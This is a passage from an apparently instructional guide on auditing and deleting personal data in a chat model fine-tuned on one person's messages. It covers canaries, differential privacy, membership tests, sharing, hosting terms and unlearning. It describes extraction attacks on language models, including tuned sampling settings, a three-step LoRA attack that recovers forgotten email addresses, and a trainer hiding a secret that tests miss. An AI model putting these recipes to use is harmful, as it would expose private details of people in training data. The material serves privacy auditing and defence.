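She can do much better because she knows how often a lucky guess would succeed and doesn't have to estimate that rate from held-back codes. She drew each code at random from 10,000, so a model that never saw it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving it as its first answer. Six correct codes out of 20 then imply an ε of at least ln(0.14/0.0001), or about 7.2. Even two out of 20 would contradict a claim of ε = 5 with δ = 0.00001, which allows a success rate of at most 1.5 percent for such a code.

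Extracting a secret from a model is no evidence that the model memorized it if the secret is easy to guess. Che and colleagues sampled text from a base model, planted it as canaries in a model trained with differential privacy (ε = 4), and sorted the canaries by how easy they were to guess. Using the base model's probabilities, without access to the trained model, they reproduced 32.1 percent of the easily guessed canaries and none of the 39 harder ones.

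They also prove that, with one guess and a success rate s, an extraction contradicts a claimed ε only if the secret has at least 1.44ε + log₂(1/s) bits of uncertainty. At ε = 5 and a success rate of 10 percent, that is 10.5 bits. A random door code has 13.3 bits, but one of Maya's 32 illnesses has only 5. Membership tests have no such minimum, and in the same experiments they separated planted from unseen canaries almost perfectly whether or not the text was easy to guess. Maya should therefore try to extract the codes and numbers, and compare membership scores for the illnesses.

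### A small archive has little room for canaries

Planting more canaries is the obvious way to address these limits. The table shows the effect of doing so in an archive of 12,000 conversations, where each canary like the sister's number takes up ten. Maya holds back as many numbers as she plants.

| Planted numbers | Conversations added | Share of the enlarged archive | Highest ε the test can show | Leak rate still possible if none comes out |
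|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 1.6% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 60 | 600 | 4.8% | 3.0 | 5% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 7.7% | 3.5 | 3% |
| 450 | 4,500 | 27% | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 45% | 5.8 | 0.3% |

Each value in the epsilon column applies to all ten conversations that contain a given number, taken together. Since epsilon adds up over copies, a lower limit of 3.5 for ten conversations implies only about 0.35 for one. Planting each canary once would test the guarantee for single conversations.

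Mitchell and colleagues had so many emails that thousands of repeated canaries made up only 6.4 percent of the training data. At the same share, Maya could plant about 80 numbers. If she planted 1,000, nearly half of the training data would consist of her giving out phone numbers. The model would learn to do this as one of its main tasks, and each real conversation would have less influence on the weights. The test would give a precise result for a different model from the one she plans to use.

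Canaries also affect each other's scores. Training on Lena's invented number changes the model's score for Tom's, whether or not Tom's was planted, especially if both appear in similar sentences. Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues call this *interference* in *Detectability without Interference* (2026) and describe IBIS, a method that reduces it. IBIS starts from training examples that strongly affect their own scores and barely affect each other's. It then adjusts them to be easier to detect, while penalizing canaries that the model represents in similar ways.

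A test of IBIS on image classifiers used 1,000 canaries, with a coin flip deciding whether each went into the training data. The penalty cut interference to about a tenth and raised the share of canaries identified from 11 to 31 percent at a 5 percent false alarm rate. Nobody has shown the same for chat models, but Maya can easily apply the lesson by varying the topics, names and wording of her canaries instead of filling in one template.

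Interference matters because the kind of test that takes less compute puts all the canaries into a single training run. The older kind trains the model many times and includes one canary in only some of the runs. Dagréou and colleagues compared the two on the same type of classifier.

| | Trainings | Computing time for the test | Identified at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One optimized canary, many runs | 1,288 | 167.5 GPU hours | 72% |
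| 1,000 IBIS canaries, one run | 1 | 0.13 GPU hours | 31% |

IBIS needed another 1.2 GPU hours to make its canaries. The percentages measure slightly different things, because the many-run figure describes one canary across many models and the one-run figure describes many canaries in one model.

The gap is more serious when the aim is to measure epsilon. In a one-run test, the tester guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were in the training data and the lowest-scoring ones weren't. Under ε-differential privacy, such a guess is right with a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73 percent at ε = 1 and 99.3 percent at ε = 5. The tester therefore needs almost perfect guesses to show a large epsilon, and a black-box attack rarely delivers them. On models that Dagréou and colleagues trained with ε = 10, the one-run test showed a lower limit of 0.98 on average. At ε = 4 it showed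 0.21, and at ε = 1 it showed 0.13, with variations between runs of about the same size. A result of 0.2 thus fits a strict guarantee and a loose one equally well. (Part of the shortfall may reflect the gap between realistic and worst-case attackers.)

### Training the model many times

Because her training runs are cheap, Maya can plant 20 numbers, train, test, throw the model away, and repeat this with new numbers until she has done fifty runs. Each run adds only 200 conversations, but together the runs test 1,000 planted numbers. If none leaked, the upper limit on the leak rate would be 0.3 percent. Shi and colleagues' training cost at most five dollars, and at that price fifty runs would cost 250 dollars. If a run takes two hours on her own computer, all fifty take about four days.

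This is the best remedy for a small archive, though the 1,000 trials aren't fully independent. Chance features of a run, such as the order of examples, affect all its canaries, so she should also report how much the leak rate varied between runs. The fifty models show how much the recipe leaks on average, but the adapter she gives to her friends comes from one run, which may have stored more than most.

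Retraining also helps with real people, but a few runs give only weak evidence. Suppose Maya compares three models trained with Ruben's messages and three trained without them, as described in the previous section, and output from each of the first three mentions illness more often than output from any of the others. If his messages had no effect, chance would produce this result once in 20 comparisons. Across 40 contacts, she should expect about two such results by chance. Before drawing conclusions about a contact, she should train five new models with that person's messages and five without them. Chance would put the first five above all the others only once in 252 comparisons.

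### Detecting a record and getting the secret out

A membership test and an extraction attempt measure different quantities. Let p₀ be the probability that a model gives a detail without having trained on it, and p₁ the probability after training. A good membership test responds to the ratio p₁/p₀, but whether anyone sees the detail depends only on p₁. For the door code in the previous section's retraining test, the ratio was 25 but p₁ was only 1 in 400, so a contact who asked once would almost certainly not see it. Conversely, if training raises the probability that the model names a friend's common illness from 30 to 40 percent, a membership test gives only a weak signal, even though the illness appears in four replies out of ten.

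Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) formalize this distinction in *Beyond Indistinguishability* and show that protection against either attack doesn't imply protection against the other. They argue that differential privacy and membership tests concern the relative increase in a text's probability, while the harm from a model reciting the text depends on its absolute probability. Che and colleagues' threshold narrows the disagreement with people who rely on differential privacy, since a strict epsilon prevents the extraction of a random code, though it may not keep the model from revealing an illness.

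Noor and colleagues tested the connection on individual canaries. They pooled 19,200 results from ordinary and clipped training, in which 3,613 canaries came out, and checked how well common scores separated those canaries from the planted ones that stayed hidden. Loss and exposure each reached an AUC of 0.69. WBC, a membership test that compares the model with a reference over short windows of text, reached only 0.54, although it had separated planted from unseen canaries with an AUC above 0.96 for several models in a related set of runs. Using WBC to pick out the numbers most in need of deletion would therefore be little better than choosing at random.

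Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for this pattern. On a model fine-tuned on emails, scores based on the model's confidence, such as the loss, tracked extraction fairly well. Scores that correct for how predictable a text was anyway are better membership tests, but they tracked extraction less well.

They also propose a measure that counts attempts. A model is *(l, b)-inextractable* if getting any protected passage of l tokens out of it takes at least 2^b attempts on average. Their estimate assumes the worst case, in which the attacker can adjust how the model samples its answers. An attacker who restricts the model to its r most probable tokens and raises the temperature can make them about equally likely, so when r is 3, a digit that ranks third comes out about one time in three. Suppose the digits of a door code rank first, second, first and third, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20,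 0.50 and 0.10. At ordinary settings the model gives the whole code once in about 330 attempts. In the worst case it takes 1 × 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 attempts, so b is about 2.6. This overstates the danger, because a real attacker doesn't know the ranks. But someone with the adapter file can try many settings, while Maya's friends on Telegram can't change any.

Che and colleagues built models at both extremes. In one, training made a secret more probable together with many decoys, so a loss test detected it perfectly, but a list of 16 guesses contained it in only 1 of 16 trials. In another, a trainer hid a secret so that the model revealed it only in unusual circumstances. Tests on the secret's original text showed little or nothing, and a check after unlearning wrongly indicated that the secret was gone. Every test they tried missed at least one of their leaks. Hiding a secret this way requires control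 of the training, so it concerns Maya mainly if she hands the job to a company or uses tampered software. If she trains at home with software she trusts, the ordinary mismatch that Noor and colleagues measured is the more likely problem.

### Averages hide the people most at risk

*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested for leaks in public models with up to 6.9 billion weights whose original training data is known. On a collection with matched training and test documents, membership scores computed from sampled text added nothing measurable to a simple classifier that never queried the model, so by that measure the model seemed to leak nothing.

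Maricato then took 500 training documents that contained an email address or phone number, gave the model the text just before the address or number, and sampled 32 continuations. For 83 documents (16.6 percent), the model produced the exact address or number. This count excludes any that the model also produced after an unrelated opening, to rule out strings common enough to appear anywhere. The rate was 36 percent for code and similar files and 12 percent for prose. These results show that a near-chance average on the membership test is no reason to skip an extraction test. The two tests used different sets of documents, so it is unclear whether the membership test failed on the documents that leaked.

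Maya needs to change Maricato's control before using it. If her bot gives her sister's number to everyone who asks for any number, an unrelated opening will produce it too, and the control would exclude the worst leak in the archive. She should instead compare the bot's output with the base model's and with held-back canaries.

Risk can also vary greatly between people. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) ran membership tests on diagnostic models patient by patient. The tests were almost always right for some patients, even where they were hardly better than guessing on average. Larger models exposed more patients, and underrepresented groups were at higher risk. A summary from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026) reports that the researchers want developers to assess the risk for individual patients before releasing a model.

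An average can hide one person's exposure. Suppose a membership test has an AUC of 1.0 for one of Maya's 40 contacts and 0.5 for the other 39. The average is 0.51, which most readers would take to mean that the model is safe. The exposed contact might be someone whose messages are unlike everyone else's, such as an uncle who writes in another language. This is a guess based on the medical results, which come from models that diagnose illness rather than write messages. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) adds that training on a patient's records also shifts a model's predictions on that patient's later records, even when their health has changed. If the same holds for chat models, Ruben might be able to use new messages, instead of his old ones, to check whether Maya had trained on him.

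The choice of canaries can also hide the worst cases. In one of Dagréou and colleagues' experiments, a one-run test identified 6 percent of ordinary training images at a 5 percent false alarm rate, which is about chance, but on the same kind of model it identified every deliberately mislabeled image. This is another reason for Maya to include some distinctive messages among her canaries.

### What an honest audit report states

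Suppose that in Maya's final test the model outputs six of 20 planted phone numbers and no door codes, and the average membership AUC over her contacts is 0.51. The table compares tempting summaries of these results with statements that the results support.

| Tempting summary | Supported statement |
|---|---|
| The bot doesn't leak door codes. | None of 20 planted codes appeared in 200 replies each. A leak rate of up to 14 percent is still possible. |
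| Thirty percent of repeated numbers leak. | Six of 20 came out, so the rate is probably between 14 and 51 percent. |
| Epsilon is 2. | The attack shows that epsilon is at least 2. The recipe adds no noise, so nothing limits it from above. |
| Membership tests do no better than chance. | The average AUC was 0.51. The highest for any one contact was 0.93, and a repeat with new models confirmed it. |
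| Nobody can get the secrets out. | The testers asked questions as a Telegram contact would. They didn't test what someone with the adapter file could do. |

The report also has to identify the exact adapter and base model, the share of canaries in the training data, and the number of times Maya trained. It should state whether she fixed the threshold before she saw the scores. If she tried several attacks, it should list them all, including those that found nothing, because a reader can't judge the best result without knowing how many she tried.

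If she gives the report to her contacts, she should replace their names with numbers and privately tell each person their own number. Naming Ruben as the person whose details the model reproduces best would give his colleagues a reason to start asking the model questions.

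## Sharing, updating and deleting a personal model

Maya's audit covers one adapter and one way of asking it questions, and both can change after release. She may let more people use the model or train it on newer messages, and Ruben may ask her to remove him from it.

### Ways to share the model

The table compares four ways to make the model available, using the attackers described in the second section.

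| Who uses the model | What an attacker can try | What Maya still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Only Maya, on her own computer | Stealing the files | Everything, if she encrypts the disk and reads drafts before sending them |
| Chosen contacts, through a bot | Asking questions based on what they already know | Who asks, how often, and what the bot may send |
| Anyone, through a public bot | Asking thousands of questions from many accounts | The filters, the logs and the off switch |
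| Anyone, with the adapter file | Reading probabilities, changing settings, training the model further | Nothing |

An app that runs the model on her contacts' phones belongs in the last row, because each copy of the app contains the adapter.

A login identifies which contact is asking, which keeps strangers out and lets Maya set a question limit for each person. But it can't stop the bot from leaking one contact's information to another, since all 40 would have a login. Instructing the bot not to discuss other people is also unreliable. Goel and colleagues found that fine-tuning damages a model's internal representation of privacy while preserving the features it needs for its task.

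A question limit helps protect secrets that the model rarely gives out. Suppose it answers with the right door code once in 400 attempts. A contact who can ask ten questions a day has a 2.5 percent chance of seeing the code on the first day, but a 92 percent chance within a hundred days. In those 1,000 replies, the right code would appear two or three times and most wrong codes would not appear at all, so a patient contact could tell which one was right. A limit on the total number of questions therefore protects more than a daily limit. Neither limit helps if the model gives out a phone number the first time somebody asks.

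The way the bot chooses its words also affects how much it leaks. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on Wikipedia text with email addresses inserted, each exactly once. They then prompted the model with 25,000 random ten-token snippets from the web and searched its replies for the addresses. When the model drew each token at random from the 40 most probable ones, it produced up to 800 times as many of the addresses as under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Maya could therefore set her bot to greedy decoding, which would also give the same answer each time someone repeated a question. This helps less against someone who knows the words that came before a secret, since sampling hardly changed the results of the repetition experiment.

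An output filter checks each reply before the software sends it. If Maya gives the filter a list of real secrets, that list becomes one more file to protect. The list also lets an attacker confirm a guess by asking the bot to repeat several phone numbers and seeing which one the filter removes. It would be better to block every string of four or more digits, including digits written as words, even though the bot could then no longer mention a year. A digit filter can't catch a reply that hints at Ruben's illness.

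### What hosting companies keep

If Maya rents a hosted service, her contacts can't reach the weights, but the provider receives her archive. Microsoft doesn't let even the customer download a model fine-tuned for its serverless service. The table summarizes the terms published by OpenAI and Microsoft, and those in AWS's *Encryption of custom models*, which covers Amazon Bedrock, and Oracle's *Data Handling in Generative AI*.

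| Company | Training data | Finished model | Questions and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stays until the customer deletes it | Job records stay until the customer deletes them | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs, or longer if the law requires |
| Microsoft | Encrypted; the customer can delete it at any time | Encrypted, for the customer's use only; the customer can delete it at any time | Human reviewers may read flagged samples |
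| AWS | Not stored after training ends | AWS stores and manages it | Usage records don't go into training |
| Oracle | Deleted from the training machines when the job ends | Not shared with suppliers of base models | Not stored |

OpenAI doesn't offer zero data retention, its strictest option, for fine-tuning. By default, it doesn't train its own models on customers' fine-tuning data. Customers can choose to share that data, and OpenAI then charges them less to use some of the resulting models. If Maya took the discount, she would be allowing OpenAI to train on her contacts' messages.

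AWS warns that a fine-tuned model can replay some of its training data, so deleting the uploaded file doesn't remove everything. The companies' built-in filters may not catch private details either. Microsoft's are designed to stop harmful content, and a friend's phone number doesn't look harmful. All these terms are promises to the customer, and Ruben has no account, so he depends on Maya to delete his data.

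Maya couldn't start fine-tuning with OpenAI now. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, on 7 May 2026 the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to organizations that had never used it, and it will stop accepting new jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. But from January, if a contact asks to have their data removed, the model's owner won't be able to retrain it there and will have to refuse the request, delete the model or start again elsewhere.

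### Training on new messages

After half a year, Maya has a new job that her model's training data doesn't cover. She can continue training the old adapter on the new messages, or discard it and train a new one from the base model on the whole archive.

Continuing to train a model on new examples can make it forget some old secrets, but it can also make it reveal others for the first time. Borkar and colleagues saw both effects when they saved a copy of the model after every tenth of its training and ran the 25,000 prompts on each copy. Some addresses that the model hadn't revealed soon after training on them came out later, after it had trained on other text. Late in training, this *assisted memorization* was about three times as common as immediate memorization.

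Whether the model revealed an address depended on what the later text contained. When Borkar and colleagues repeated the intervening training with different text, the addresses they tested came out in only 36 percent of trials on average. When they removed later passages that shared names with the affected addresses, the model revealed only 10 of the 177. New messages about a brother-in-law with the same surname might therefore lead the model to reveal her sister's old email address. The door code is probably at less risk, since it contains no name that later messages could repeat.

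Adding people to the training data can also expose those already in it. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models from the same base on a tenth of the addresses, two tenths, and so on up to all of them. With random sampling, the model trained on half the addresses revealed 57, and the one trained on all of them revealed 283. Some increase is natural when there are more addresses to find, but the addresses in the smallest set also came out up to about 7.5 times as often when the model was also trained on the others. If Maya adds a year of chats with new colleagues, she should repeat her leak tests for everyone, including people whose data haven't changed.

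Training a new adapter for each update is better than training the old one on the whole archive again. If she kept the old adapter, the oldest messages would have had five passes after four updates, and leakage rises with every pass. With a new adapter, each message gets one pass, and deleting someone later is simpler because nothing carries over from earlier adapters.

### Secrets that come back

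Continued training can also hide a detail from Maya's tests without removing it. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li and colleagues trained models on 3,000 names paired with email addresses from the Enron collection. They then trained them on Wikipedia text that contained none of the pairs, after which the models gave fewer of 100 target addresses when asked. An attacker who had only the later model could recover some of them in three steps:

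1. Ask the model for people's email addresses, six times for each name.
2. Keep the 50 answers to which the model gives the highest probability, without knowing whether they are right.
3. Train a rank-16 LoRA adapter on those answers.

This raised the number of correct addresses by 6 to 21 out of 100 on six models with 0.1 to 4 billion weights. The table shows results from several versions of the experiment on GPT-2 Medium. *Negative preference optimization* (NPO) is an unlearning method.

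| Version | Correct before the attack | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Model had trained on the target addresses | 42 | 63 |
| Same model, but the attacker used only names from outside its training data | 42 | 57 |
| Model had never trained on the target addresses | 13 | 13 |
| Addresses were random strings | 1 | 1 |
| Milder unlearning with NPO | 71 | 71 |
| Stronger unlearning with NPO | 32 | 32 |

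The third row shows that the attack brought back something the model had learned earlier, since the same adapters didn't help a model that had never seen the targets. The 13 correct answers in that row are guesses, which were possible because Li and colleagues had derived the names from the addresses. That makes this an easy test for the attacker. Maya's door code is more like a random string. In an earlier version of the experiment, a model that had learned 95 of 100 such strings gave one of them after the Wikipedia training and two after the attack.

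An attacker who knows some true details can do much better. Training on 50 genuine pairs raised one model's score from 21 to 70, while training on its own guesses raised it to 30. Maya's contacts know many true details about each other, but they can't run this attack through her bot. The attacker has to read the model's probabilities and train it further, which requires the adapter file or similar access.

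### Retraining without Ruben

Suppose Ruben asks Maya to remove him from the model. According to *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), *exact* unlearning has to produce a model that nobody could distinguish from one trained from scratch on the remaining data. The simplest way is to do that training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) considers this infeasible for very large models, but Maya's archive changed only the adapter, and training a new one costs a few dollars at most. She should

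1. switch the bot off;
2. remove him from the training copy of the archive, as in the retraining test but including voice recordings and transcripts, and from the searchable store with its summaries;
3. train a new adapter from the base model with the same recipe;
4. repeat the leak tests, for Ruben and for the other contacts;
5. delete the old adapter, its intermediate versions, and any uploaded files and backups that contain his data.

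She can keep the chat with Ruben on her phone, as long as she leaves it out of future exports.

Maya has to test the other contacts because removing one person's details can expose another's. Borkar and colleagues removed every address they had extracted from the training data, retrained from the base model and ran the same 25,000 prompts. The model no longer produced the old addresses, but it produced new ones. It took four rounds of removal before the prompts extracted no addresses. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Both kinds of removal exposed more new addresses than retraining five times on the full data, so chance differences between runs don't explain the result. The model had already given these addresses a fairly high probability before the removal, so Maya should first check the details that scored just below the leaked ones in her last audit.

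### Why a cheaper method is harder to trust

*Approximate* unlearning adjusts the finished model instead of training a new one. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested three such methods, including NPO, at a scale close to Maya's. They fine-tuned rank-16 adapters on 1,000 texts, tried to remove 200 of them, and compared the results with adapters retrained on the other 800. The original training took 186 weight updates, and retraining took 150.

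A model passed if it met three conditions at once:

- A membership test could barely distinguish the deleted texts from texts the model had never trained on (an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55).
- The loss on the deleted texts rose at least half as much as it did with retraining, while the loss on the others hardly changed.
- Perplexity on the remaining texts and on new text rose by no more than 10 percent.

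On a set of scientific abstracts, the retrained model passed in all three runs. None of the approximate methods passed with any of the settings tested, though Gulati and Wunder don't conclude that the methods can never work. Several settings of *gradient ascent*, which trains the model to predict the deleted texts worse, passed the membership test on average, but they ruined the model, making its perplexity at least twelve times higher on the texts it was meant to keep. If Maya looked only at the membership score, she would mistake this damage for successful forgetting.

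The membership test can also be misleading after a proper deletion. On a set of books, the test had an AUC of 0.26, instead of about 0.5, on a model retrained without the 200 texts when the comparison texts came from a different group of books. When Gulati and Wunder drew them from the same group, the AUC was 0.52. Maya should therefore compare Ruben's messages with similar chats that she kept out of training, and first check that the comparison gives about 0.5 on a model she knows was trained on neither set.

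Retraining a model without certain texts can also reveal which texts were deleted. Gulati and Wunder compared the loss on each text before and after retraining, and separated the deleted texts from the rest almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. If only one text in a hundred were deleted, they estimate that 37 to 79 percent of the texts flagged by their two best tests would be ones that had been deleted. If Maya publishes both the old and new adapters, somebody who has them and some of Ruben's messages could discover that he asked to be removed.

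### What retraining doesn't reach

Anyone who downloaded the old adapter still has it, unchanged. Maya can replace the file on the public hub and ask people she knows to delete their copies, but she can't check whether they did. If she used a hosted service, she has to delete the model and the training files there separately, and the conversations may stay in the company's logs for some weeks.

Messages from other contacts may also mention Ruben. *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that even after exact unlearning, a model can reveal confidential information that can be inferred from other data. Suppose a friend from the quiz team writes "Is he through the chemo yet?" and Maya answers "Two more rounds". A search for "Ruben" finds neither message, and Maya's answer is a training target. If she can't find every such exchange, she could drop the chats of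 the people who talk about him most. The model would then lose some of what it learned about how she writes to them, because of a request they didn't make.

Retraining also doesn't affect replies the old model has already sent. These remain on the phones of Maya's contacts, who may have forwarded them or taken screenshots. She can delete the bot's messages from Telegram and correct anything false it said about Ruben, but only if she has kept the logs long enough to find those messages.

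Those replies can also get back into the model. If the bot answers from Maya's own account, her next export will include its messages as hers. The new model could then be trained on a sentence in which the old bot told a colleague about Ruben's chemo, even though she had deleted everything Ruben wrote. She can avoid this by running the bot from a separate account and excluding that account from every export. Drafts that the model wrote and she sent herself will still appear as her messages, so she has to search them for mentions of Ruben along with the messages she wrote.
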